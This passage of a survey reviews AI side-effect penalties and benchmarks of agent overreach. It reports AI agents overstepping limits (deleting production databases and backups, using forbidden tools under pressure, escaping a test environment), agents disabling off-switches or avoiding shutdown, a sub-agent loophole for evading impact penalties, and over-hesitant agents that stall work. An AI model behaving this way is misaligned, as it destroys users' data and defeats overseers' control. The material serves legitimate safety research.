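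This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a box that blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box aside, or save a little time by pushing it into a corner, where it stays stuck. Strictly speaking, even pushing it aside is irreversible, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. The penalty is therefore the same either way, so the agent takes the faster route and leaves the box in the corner.

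Their alternative, *relative reachability*, depends on how many states become harder to reach, and by how much. If s is the current state and b the baseline state, the penalty is

the average over all states x of max(0, R(b → x) − R(s → x)).

To see how this works, suppose a server can hold two, one or no copies of a contract. At each step an agent can make a copy if at least one exists, delete a copy or do nothing. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

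| Copies now | Reachability of two copies | Reachability of one copy | Reachability of no copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| One | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent deletes a duplicate, only the state with two copies becomes harder to reach than if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is (1 − 0.9) / 3, or about 0.03. If it deletes the last copy, it can no longer reach the states with one or two copies, and the penalty is (0.9 + 1) / 3, or about 0.63. The penalty for deleting the last copy is therefore 19 times as large, even though no one told the agent that contracts matter.

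### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its task. For each one, Q(a) is the most auxiliary reward the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued only that reward. The agent learns from

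task reward − μ × (sum of |Q(a) − Q(nothing)|) / (sum of Q(nothing)),

where both sums run over all the auxiliary rewards. Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could have achieved after doing nothing.

If the auxiliary goals in the server example are to have two copies, one copy and no copies, the table gives their attainable values after each action. Deleting a duplicate changes these values by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.09, so the penalty is 0.29 / 2.71, or about 0.11. Deleting the last copy changes them by 0.9, 1 and 0.1, so the penalty is 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. If the agent earns 0.3 points for each file it deletes and μ is 1, deleting the duplicate scores about 0.19, doing nothing scores 0 and deleting the last copy scores about −0.41. The agent therefore deletes the duplicate and keeps the last copy, as it would for any μ between about 0.42 and 2.8.

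Both methods would penalise deleting the only copy of a useless log file as much as deleting the contract, because they protect everything that nobody can replace.

The auxiliary goals need not include what people want. Turner and colleagues argue that very different goals often depend on the same things, and give the example of a factory robot with a badly written reward. Spilling paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and breaking a machine interferes with making any of its products, probably including the one the designers had in mind. If the robot preserves its ability to pursue many goals, the designers can correct the reward later and still get what they wanted.

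Relative reachability penalises only lost abilities, while attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing, so avoiding shutdown makes it better able to pursue nearly any goal. If only losses counted, the agent could hide from its designers without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues respond that penalising gains can also hinder changes that people want. For example, clearing a disk could incur a penalty because an agent with 400 gigabytes of free space can do more than one with a full disk.

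### The gridworld tests

Both groups tested their penalties in *gridworlds*, simulated rooms made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and measure. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the sushi. With the never-acted baseline, most measures led it to put the vase back on the belt. The unreachability penalty failed the box test with every baseline. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests.

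One version of relative reachability also passed with the never-acted baseline. It had no discount, so it penalised only states the agent could no longer reach at all. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it carried no penalty and the agent had nothing to offset.

These results make the methods look a little better than they are, because the researchers chose the penalty weight for each combination that did best on a hidden score that included the side effects. A designer working in an unfamiliar environment would not have such a score.

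Turner and colleagues tested agents in five rooms. In the first two, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. In the third, it could disable an off-switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached the goal. The fourth contained the vase on the belt, and in the fifth, the agent had to avoid blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The main agent had 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards, a penalty weight of 0.67 and a perfect model that predicted nine steps ahead.

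| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
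| Attainable utility, never-acted baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Attainable utility, only losses penalised | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains. The table is therefore stronger evidence for those two design choices than for one measure over the other.

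A version of their agent without a predictive model disabled the off-switch, which shows how much a delayed effect can distort the penalty. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for each step the agent stays on, and it has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so comparing disabling it now with doing nothing, one step ahead, gives a penalty of only 1. Comparing staying on with being switched off gives a penalty of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

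In the crate room, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect. This supports the claim that different goals depend on the same things, though in a very small world. The tests also revealed an upper limit on μ, since the agent never went to the goal when μ was above 1. The goal was worth 1 point, but reaching it ended the episode, so the agent could earn no more auxiliary reward and incurred a penalty of μ.

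### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a much harder set of tests, which *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes as a way to measure progress on avoiding side effects. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent can disturb a pattern just by walking up to it, and the damage may then spread. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds.

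Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents on four SafeLife tasks. The reward depended on creating grey cells or removing red ones, and green cells did not affect it. They measured side effects by comparing the green patterns at the end of an episode with how they would have looked if the agent had left them alone.

Learning to pursue many auxiliary goals would have taken too long in such a large environment, so the experiment used only one. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each of the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to increase this reward, then started on the real task with a gradually increasing penalty.

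| Task | Side effects, relative to an agent with no penalty | Task reward, relative to the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

It is impressive that one arbitrary number could reduce damage this much, but the agents still caused a good deal of it. The penalty also slowed the agent in the task with more green patterns, where an episode took about 780 steps with the penalty and 472 without. In the task with new cells, however, the agent with the penalty took only 67% as long as the agent without one, so avoiding side effects does not always make an agent slower.

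Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state. In the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, this penalty generally did at least as well on side effects but led to less reward. When cells kept appearing on their own, the agent with this starting-state baseline wandered around and usually earned no reward.

The researchers tested the agents in the same environments used for training, which probably made the results look better. In further tests on the easy task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training environments, though even the worst setting of the method beat the agent with no penalty. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards made the results worse, although adding more had helped in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain why. At high penalty weights, the agent stopped moving.

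### Leaving room for future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from one reason side effects matter, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore earns a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state of the environment. The bonus is an average over these tasks, and a task that would take N steps contributes γ^N, so quick tasks add more than slow ones and impossible tasks add nothing.

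The bonus alone would encourage interference. Once a customer eats the sushi, no future task can involve that dish, so the agent has a reason to take it away. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with an imaginary reference agent, which does nothing during the current task and then attempts the same future tasks. If the real agent would need N steps for a future task and the reference agent N′, the contribution becomes

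γ^max(N, N′).

Suppose the real agent could complete a task in 3 steps and the reference agent in 5. The contribution is γ⁵, so the real agent gains nothing by making the task easier than it would have been. If the reference agent could never complete the task because the customer has eaten the sushi, the contribution is zero whatever the real agent does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to interfere, provided that each action has only one possible result. Under the same condition, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

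They compared it with a bonus for being able to return to the starting state. That bonus is useless if the task is irreversible. For example, an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and after that it has no more bonus to lose by damaging the kitchen. In rooms where the agent had to collect coins, which disappeared when it picked them up, the bonus prevented no side effects.

With the reference agent, the exact version of the future-tasks method caused no interference or side effects in any room where the researchers could run it. Without the reference agent, it interfered by taking the sushi. The exact version ran out of memory in a room with three boxes and three coins. In that room, an approximate version using a small neural network averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

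*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to robots by estimating how much work the current plan will add to later tasks. In one example, a robot has to move a block out of the way. A short-sighted planner has the robot put it in a blue area, where it blocks the next task and has to be moved again. With the new method, the robot does slightly more work at first to put the block somewhere harmless. This saves the robot work overall, but it protects other people only if the expected tasks include what they will need.

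### When doing nothing is a poor standard

The future-tasks paper also moved away from the stepwise baseline that Krakovna and colleagues had favoured two years earlier. Suppose a robot has to open a door on its way to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. When the robot opens the door, a stepwise penalty with predictions already includes the broken vase, because it predicts what would happen if the robot then did nothing. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Closing the door would save the vase but not remove the penalty, so the robot has no reason to close it. A never-acted baseline gives the robot a reason to close the door, because the vase would have survived if the robot had stayed at home.

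But the never-acted baseline also encourages the agent to put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues proposed preventing this by rewarding every state in which the task remains complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work might lead it to ignore harm that follows from the work. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid shutdown. They suggest letting the agent reverse the steps it took towards its goal, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of reaching it. The agent would need a causal model to distinguish those steps from the consequences. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a distinct goal state.

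Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a car on a winding road stops steering, it crashes. A stepwise baseline then includes the crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues suggested following the road as the baseline, but noted that this is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues say that designers need safe baselines before they can use impact penalties for continuous control. In the future-tasks paper, by contrast, the baseline only describes what happens by default and need not be safe. That makes sense for an agent entering a room where other things are already happening, but much less sense for one that is already driving.

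The predictions also wrongly assume that the agent stops acting after the action being evaluated. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that jumps but, in the prediction, can't prepare for its landing. They recommend predicting what the agent would actually do next. In the website repair, taking the site offline looks disastrous if the prediction ends there, but harmless if it includes the agent's next step of restoring the site.

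Their survey also gives a case where the smaller change does more harm. Suppose a chemical plant can make the same product by two reactions, one releasing 10 tonnes of oxygen and the other 2 tonnes of poison. A penalty on the mass of waste favours the poisonous reaction over the other at every weight, and a high enough weight shuts the plant down. Attainable utility preservation could avoid this if the auxiliary goals reflected how bad poison is, but designers would then have to describe their values again. Lindner and colleagues also suggest that a high penalty could signal the agent to ask its designer, which seems more practical than relying on the penalty alone in every case.

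### Giving the power to another system

Attainable utility and relative reachability measure what *the agent* can do. Naiff and Goel report a loophole that Armstrong found in such measures. Suppose an agent could take control of 100 computers. This would greatly help it pursue most goals, so the penalty would be large. But it could instead build a sub-agent that takes the computers and does not share them. The original agent's own abilities would hardly change, so the penalty would be small.

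The loophole lets the agent avoid penalties for gaining abilities, but not for losing them. It also requires that building the sub-agent incurs little penalty, and that the agent does not control the sub-agent when the sub-agent starts to act, since the sub-agent's actions would otherwise count as the agent's own. According to Naiff and Goel, these conditions are not very restrictive.

Penalising only losses avoids the loophole but may let the agent disable its off-switch. Penalising gains as well protects the switch when the agent acts alone, but a sub-agent can get around the penalty.

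In reply to a similar objection, Turner has argued that an agent that arranges for another system to make as many paperclips as possible has increased its own ability to have paperclips made. The plan would therefore conflict with the idea of preserving attainable utility. This is a fair defence of the general idea, but a formula that measures the wrong abilities could still fail to penalise the plan.

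### Low impact, or only fewer side effects

In an online discussion of attainable utility preservation, a critic told Turner that low impact is the wrong aim because people want general AI to have a large and beneficial impact. The critic argued that a penalty should stop the agent from destroying options without stopping it from gaining abilities. The critic also thought that penalising gains sacrificed a lot to make an agent accept being switched off, and wanted researchers to look for other ways first.

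Turner saw an agent's reluctance to improve itself as an advantage. He wanted to use such agents as safe question-answering systems that could help people solve technical problems in AI alignment. He agreed that low impact would not secure a good future in the long run. But he argued that if an agent can freely make itself more powerful, the side-effect measure has to be almost exactly right, because the agent may become extremely good at finding the measure's flaws. He also suspected that identifying only the *bad* side effects would require a full account of human values, though he allowed that an approximation might work well enough with less effort.

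Their disagreement depends partly on what the agent is for. Turner's restriction would only slightly hinder an agent that clears a disk, if the designers exempted the free space itself, but it would be a much greater hindrance to one that needs new abilities to cure a disease.

However, an agent can do terrible things without gaining power. One commenter imagined a health assistant whose objective is maximised when the patient dies, because a dead person can't fall ill. Killing the patient would not make the assistant more powerful, and would probably get it switched off. Turner replied that his argument was about catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, and accepted that the agent might still do bad things. His method also penalises the loss of abilities, which a shutdown would cause. That might deter this assistant from killing the patient, but for reasons that have little to do with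 the value of the patient's life.

### Outside simple environments

The agents in these experiments were tiny by present standards, and none of them used language. Some later work still uses SafeLife. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trains a separate safety agent on the measured side effects, aiming to reuse it for other tasks. Another approach, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), extends attainable utility preservation to other scoring functions and adjusts the penalty weight during use.

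Osogami (2025) concludes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds. The main obstacle is that these measures require the agent to observe the state of its environment, and an advanced agent may work in environments that nobody can observe completely. For example, an agent on an office file server can list the files, but it can't observe which ones a lawyer has printed or what a colleague plans to do with them next week.

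Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very little risk, regulators could allow sequences of T. This requires no description of the environment, but it assumes that developers can recognise and remove harmful single actions. That assumption fails for the file server, because the same delete command is harmful only if no other copy exists.

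## What happens when present-day agents are told to limit time, cost and harm

A language-model agent on the office file server receives the manager's request as text, along with much other text, and all of it can affect what the agent does next. The agent doesn't calculate which options a deletion would destroy.

The developer first trains a language model to predict human writing, then trains it further on worked examples, rewards for completing tasks and people's judgements of its answers. The company that offers the agent adds standing instructions, such as a rule to confirm before doing anything irreversible. The model also receives the manager's request and a description of each tool. It writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model reports that the job is finished. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*,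 call this software the *harness*. The harness controls which tools the model can use and how much it can do without asking.

The words "as quickly as possible" make an agent more likely to issue some commands and less likely to issue others, much as they would influence a technician. The agent does not score every possible plan for minutes, dollars and harm and then pick the best total. Schneier and Raghavan give the example of a friend asked for coffee, who would pour a cup or buy one but wouldn't bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger, although the request forbids neither. Training on human writing gives a model much of this background knowledge, but rewarding it for completing tasks may also make it too ready to complete them. As in the dispute over understanding and wanting, the knowledge helps only if the agent acts on it.

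### How often agents do more than the task requires

In 2026 a coding agent erased the production database of a company called PocketOS during a migration. The agent used one of Anthropic's Claude models and ran in Cursor, a program for writing software. Jer Crane, who reported the incident, said the deletion took 9 seconds. The agent also destroyed the backup, which was on the same storage volume. There was no confirmation prompt that would have let a person stop it.

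In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often incidents like this happen, using 500 harmless requests and about 7,500 runs. In one task, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents in the paper's illustration also deleted the passwords.

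Qu and colleagues call an action *overeager* if the request doesn't authorise it and it either changes something or reads a sensitive file. Each task includes traps, and software checks the record of the run to see whether the agent triggered any. On average, agents triggered a trap in about 11% of runs. A person who rechecked 50 runs rejected about a quarter of the cases the software had flagged as overeager, but found none that it had missed. The true rate may therefore be somewhat lower.

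*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark by many of the same researchers, found a higher rate of overreach, at 19.5% of 10,000 runs. Its software concentrated part of the testing on the kinds of task that most often caused overreach, and added small nudges to the requests or files. The researchers therefore describe the result as the rate at which their method can *elicit* overreach, which is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use.

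Both benchmarks tested the same four coding agents with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Agent product | Overreach in the first benchmark | Overreach in *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

The choice of product matters a great deal even when the model stays the same. In *SNARE*, it accounted for 56% of the explained variation, compared with 21% for the model. The two benchmarks give opposite results for OpenHands. It had a low rate in the first, which the paper attributes to its asking before continuing, but it ranked worst in the second.

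Part of the explanation may be how each benchmark counts overreaching. *SNARE* also flags a run if the agent adds or removes any file that the task didn't call for, even one the user would have accepted, so an agent that leaves a harmless temporary file behind counts as overreaching. Neither column alone is a sound basis for choosing a product.

There is still little research on this behaviour. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only one paper in its category for measuring unrequested actions.

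Agents also overreach outside programming. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested them in simulated economies with rules. Depending on the model, they broke a rule in 10.1% to 29.5% of cases where nobody asked or pressed them to. The rate was 11.4% for GPT-5.4 and 22.9% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. These agents were only pursuing their task, as the manager's agent would be.

### Whether a stated boundary helps

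Qu and colleagues tested whether instructions reduce overreach. They wrote two versions of each of 76 requests, identical except that one included a block of text setting out what the user had authorised. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overreach with the boundary stated | Overreach without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
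| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

This is good evidence that a specific boundary can help, but the size of the effect is much less certain. When the researchers also randomly varied the style of the request, the number of distracting files and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. They regard the larger figure as an upper limit for especially sensitive tasks. Results on the small set were also unstable. Repeating the MiniMax test without the boundary gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

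The experiment supports a weaker claim than Qu and colleagues' conclusion that agents match the wording of the boundary instead of working out for themselves where the task ends. A sensible person would also follow a written boundary, so the low rates in the first column do not indicate poor understanding. The second column is more worrying because it shows how often an agent goes too far when it has to infer the boundary.

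An agent told to act "harmlessly" is in much the same position, because it has to respect a boundary that the instruction doesn't specify. "Delete only files in the temporary folder" makes the boundary explicit. The experiment tested an explicit boundary like that one, so it doesn't show that a general adverb would have the same effect.

An agent can break even a clear prohibition. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to the incident record that Qu and colleagues cite in *SNARE*, the agent destroyed 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies.

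In one simulated economy with a limit on the size of a financial position, two models broke the limit in 92% and 94% of cases when nobody had asked them to, but none of the eight models broke it when the user explicitly asked for a violation. The improper request may have drawn the agents' attention to a rule they otherwise overlooked while doing the task. If so, naming the particular harm to avoid could work better than a general request for caution.

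### When time or money runs short

An instruction to act "quickly" or "costlessly" can conflict with a rule, and several experiments have deliberately created such conflicts. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) adapted three existing benchmarks and added a medical scenario. In one case, the agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using a plane. It searches the trains, finds that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and books a flight as an "exception". When the request contained no urgent language, the agent ran into the same problem but explained that no permitted route was available.

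Jiang and Tang measured the average share of applicable rules that an agent followed at each step. They also tested three remedies. One repeated the rules prominently in the instructions, another told the agent to check its plan for violations before acting, and the third kept urgent messages and failed attempts away from the part of the system that made plans.

| Agent | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure |
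|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o, rules repeated | 68.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o, plan checked first | 70.9% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o, planner shielded | 70.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, rules repeated | 52.3% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, planner shielded | 68.3% | 55.8% |

Repeating the rules helped the weaker Qwen model at both levels of pressure but did not help GPT-4o, and neither model became much less sensitive to pressure. Shielding the planner from pressure helped Gemini considerably and GPT-4o only slightly. Shielding isn't always desirable, because a planner that isn't given a real deadline can't plan for it.

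Jiang and Tang think that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because stronger models produced more elaborate justifications for breaking rules. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from five models and GPT-4o graded the justifications, including its own. The models are also old, and nothing real was at stake. The fall in rule-following is more convincing because it occurred in all five models.

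A long task may make an agent less compliant even without urgent language. In a preliminary test, Jiang and Tang extended a travel-planning task to more than 50 steps, and separately made its tools unreliable. Each change reduced compliance. It fell more for the user's explicit requirements than for common-sense ones, so an agent could still produce a plausible itinerary that ignored the budget.

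*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) applies pressure in finer steps. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the agent a safe tool and a forbidden one that would achieve the same result. The instructions describe the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error isn't its fault. The agent then receives up to 12 increasingly insistent messages from increasingly senior people, applying one of six kinds of pressure, such as a shortage of time or money.

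All six kinds made agents more likely to use the forbidden tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, scoring 79.0% on the benchmark's measure of this tendency. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8%, but this rose to 59.3% when the tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though the tool's description and warnings were the same. An agent told to act "harmlessly" may therefore respond more to how dangerous a command sounds than to what it does, and so may miss the danger of an ordinary-looking command that deletes the only copy of a contract.

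These scores measure whether an agent will give up when it can only finish a job by breaking a rule. Most jobs can be finished without breaking one, and the words "as quickly, harmlessly, and costlessly as possible" put much less pressure on an agent than a dozen messages from senior managers. But a routine job can become impossible within the rules, for example when the only large files left on a server are ones the agent isn't allowed to delete. The request for speed then makes it harder for the agent to report that the job can't be done.

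### The Genie coefficient

Schneier and Raghavan point out that the main benchmarks measure what AI can do, but none measures whether it does what the user means. In July 2026 they proposed a *Genie coefficient*, named after the Gini coefficient of economic inequality. It would measure the gap between what a reasonable person would have taken the user's request to mean and what the system did.

They distinguish two kinds of failure, which can both occur in a single job. In a *Dionysus* failure, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, the agent follows the instruction literally and produces a result the user never intended. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change the user's phone number. In a *golem* failure, the agent achieves the intended result but causes harmful side effects. Asked to buy a ticket for a popular concert, it might pose as millions of buyers and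 crowd out everyone else. On the file server, wiping the disk to "free up space" would be a Dionysus failure, while deleting the right files but crashing the accounts program to unlock them would be a golem failure.

Schneier and Raghavan propose tests that would offer tempting shortcuts and include some tasks that nobody can complete honestly. They would run the same model in several harnesses to see which restrictions work, and give more weight to failures that cause more harm. They also want scores to reflect an agent's worst behaviour instead of its best.

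A test that counted only such failures would give a perfect score to an agent that did nothing. An agent that completed 10 of 100 jobs and refused the other 90 would outscore one that completed 95 properly and botched 5. Schneier and Raghavan say testers shouldn't measure genie-like behaviour in isolation, since an agent could also get a perfect score by stalling or asking endless questions. Qu and colleagues' benchmarks already follow this advice in part by recording task completion separately from overreach.

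Some extra initiative is useful. Schneier and Raghavan describe how the programmer Simon Willison asked an agent to find the cause of a stray scroll bar. The agent opened browsers, wrote a screenshot tool, built a page that reproduced the fault and started a local web server to collect measurements, and it did find the fault. Benchmark designers would have to decide whether a reasonable person would object to those steps, and reasonable people may disagree.

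The proposal has no formula or results yet. It calls for permissive tests inside an isolated copy of a real system, and a reader of the essay doubted that the isolation would work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its security tests had escaped the test environment and attacked another company.

### Adjusting a penalty during use

Designers must choose the weight of an impact penalty in advance, and a poor choice makes the system reckless or useless. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a May 2026 paper by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, replaces the fixed weight with one that changes after each action. The method builds on attainable utility preservation but doesn't need to calculate what the agent could achieve.

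At each step, the main agent proposes several actions and gives each one a score U for usefulness. One of them is a fallback assumed to be safe, such as referring the decision to a person. Several weaker models, called overseers, also score each action. The penalty D is the total difference between their scores for an action and their scores for the fallback. The system picks the action with the highest value of

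U − μD.

Afterwards it finds out whether the action did harm. If L is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, α is the target rate of harm and s is a step size, the penalty weight becomes

new μ = old μ + s(L − α).

With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, one harmful action raises μ by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, while one harmless action lowers it by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action, so the two balance when one action in 20 is harmful, which is the 5% target.

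This also explains the guarantee. After n actions, μ has changed by s times the difference between the number of harmful actions and αn. Some value M of the weight is high enough to make the system always choose the fallback, provided that every other action has a penalty above zero. The fallback does no harm, so above M the weight can only fall, and it can never exceed M + s. If μ starts at μ₀, it follows that

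harm rate ≤ α + ((M − μ₀)/s + 1)/n.

Suppose M is 3, μ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.3. The second term is then 11/n, so a system with a 5% target causes harm in at most 8.7% of its first 300 actions and at most 5.4% of its first 3,000. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the situations the system faces.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software bugs. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough fix, a moderate one and a minimal one, with the minimal fix serving as the fallback. In about half the cases, they secretly instructed it to hide a security flaw in the thorough fix. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, then rated each fix in ten calls after seeing four random files from the project.

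| Method | Chosen repairs with a planted flaw | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal repair | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough repair | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of planted flaws stayed close to the target throughout, but the safety limit meant that far fewer faults were fixed. Always choosing the thorough repair fixed 17 percentage points more faults than always choosing the minimal one, and under the 5% target that gain shrank to 2.3 points. The trade-off was smaller in a text-based adventure game in which people had labelled the unethical choices. There, a 15% target reduced the rate of avoidable violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the agent's reward.

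The guarantee holds even with poor overseers. If their scores contained no useful information about harm, the weight would still rise after each failure until the system used the fallback often enough to meet the guarantee. Better overseers let the system do more useful work at the same rate of harm.

The method depends on finding out what went wrong. In the software test, the controller always received correct feedback on whether each chosen repair contained a planted flaw, but in an office, nobody may notice a missing contract for months. Overman and Bayati extend the bound to delayed reports. A delay of up to d actions adds at most d/n to the bound over the first n actions. If reports can arrive 100 jobs late, this adds up to 10 percentage points over the first 1,000 jobs.

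They also say that the method is poorly suited to preventing rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate. The weight rises only after a system has caused harm, and a 1% target permits about ten lost contracts in 1,000 jobs.

### Teaching an agent what its tools do

An agent has to recognise an irreversible step before it can avoid one. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office that labels each tool by whether it only calculates something, reads information, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients may already have read it. Before taking an irreversible action, the agent should propose it and wait for the user to confirm.

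The labels let software check a run by replaying it, without a person or another model to judge it. The check also fails an agent that repeats an action such as creating an event, or that changes something without reading its current state first.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 21,000 examples of good tool use. Before training, it completed 53% of 498 office tasks and took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation. The first trained version completed 99% and took no such actions. The researchers then tested several versions in an online shop whose tools were not in the training examples.

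| Version of the model | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed irreversible actions in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.4% | 7 |
| After training | 82.6% | 24 |
| Trained with effect labels visible and some tools renamed | 83.9% | 19 |
| Also trained to decline when no tool fits | 73.9% | 64 |
| Also trained on pairs of good and bad actions | 67.1% | 5 |

Training made the agent better at shopping but less careful with other people's money. Kovalenko and Redchych think it had learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than a general rule. The model never saw the effect labels in the basic training, so they added the labels to the tool descriptions and renamed some tools. Unconfirmed actions fell from 24 to 19, but this could be due to chance. The version with the fewest unconfirmed actions also completed the fewest tasks.

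These models are small, and larger ones may generalise better. But the trained version looked almost perfect in the office setting, so a developer who tests an agent only on familiar tools could easily overestimate its caution.

### Asking what the requester left out

An agent that doesn't know whether a folder matters can guess from context or ask. Guessing saves the manager's time and usually works for ordinary requests, but agents may also guess when they have no basis for it. Kovalenko and Redchych included tasks in which the user mentions a first name that two contacts share. Although the agent had instructions to ask for missing information, no version of the model asked which contact the user meant. When scheduling meetings, one trained version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 cases, about as often as if it had chosen at random.

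Kovalenko and Redchych cite earlier work that traces this habit to training models to predict the next word, which teaches them to fill a gap instead of pointing it out. They also cite work suggesting that developers have to teach models to ask by training them on examples of good questions. Their own results are consistent with this, since punishing wrong guesses during training didn't lead the model to ask.

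The value of a question depends on how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be. If a question takes the user a minute and inviting the wrong person wastes 20 minutes, the agent should ask unless it is more than 95% sure. If losing a contract would cost $10,000 and a question takes $5 of the manager's time, the agent should ask whenever the chance of losing the contract is above 0.05%.

However, a server might hold 1,000 folders that the agent is unsure about. If the manager took 30 seconds to answer a question about each one, answering them all would take more than eight hours, and the manager would probably start approving everything without reading it. It would be better for the agent to ask once whether it may delete everything nobody has opened since 2020, apart from contracts and accounts.

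Agents can also be too hesitant. When users told the untrained Qwen model to cancel an event and said there was no need to ask, it completed only 32% of those tasks, while the trained versions completed nearly all of them.

An agent can ask the user questions without finishing less work. In Qu and colleagues' first benchmark, OpenHands completed 75% of tasks, slightly more than the three products that asked less. The comparison somewhat favours OpenHands, because the researchers left out its runs that timed out. However, an agent asks only about risks it has identified. Asking whether to delete a database won't help much if neither the agent nor the user realises that the backup is on the same volume.

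### Limits outside the model

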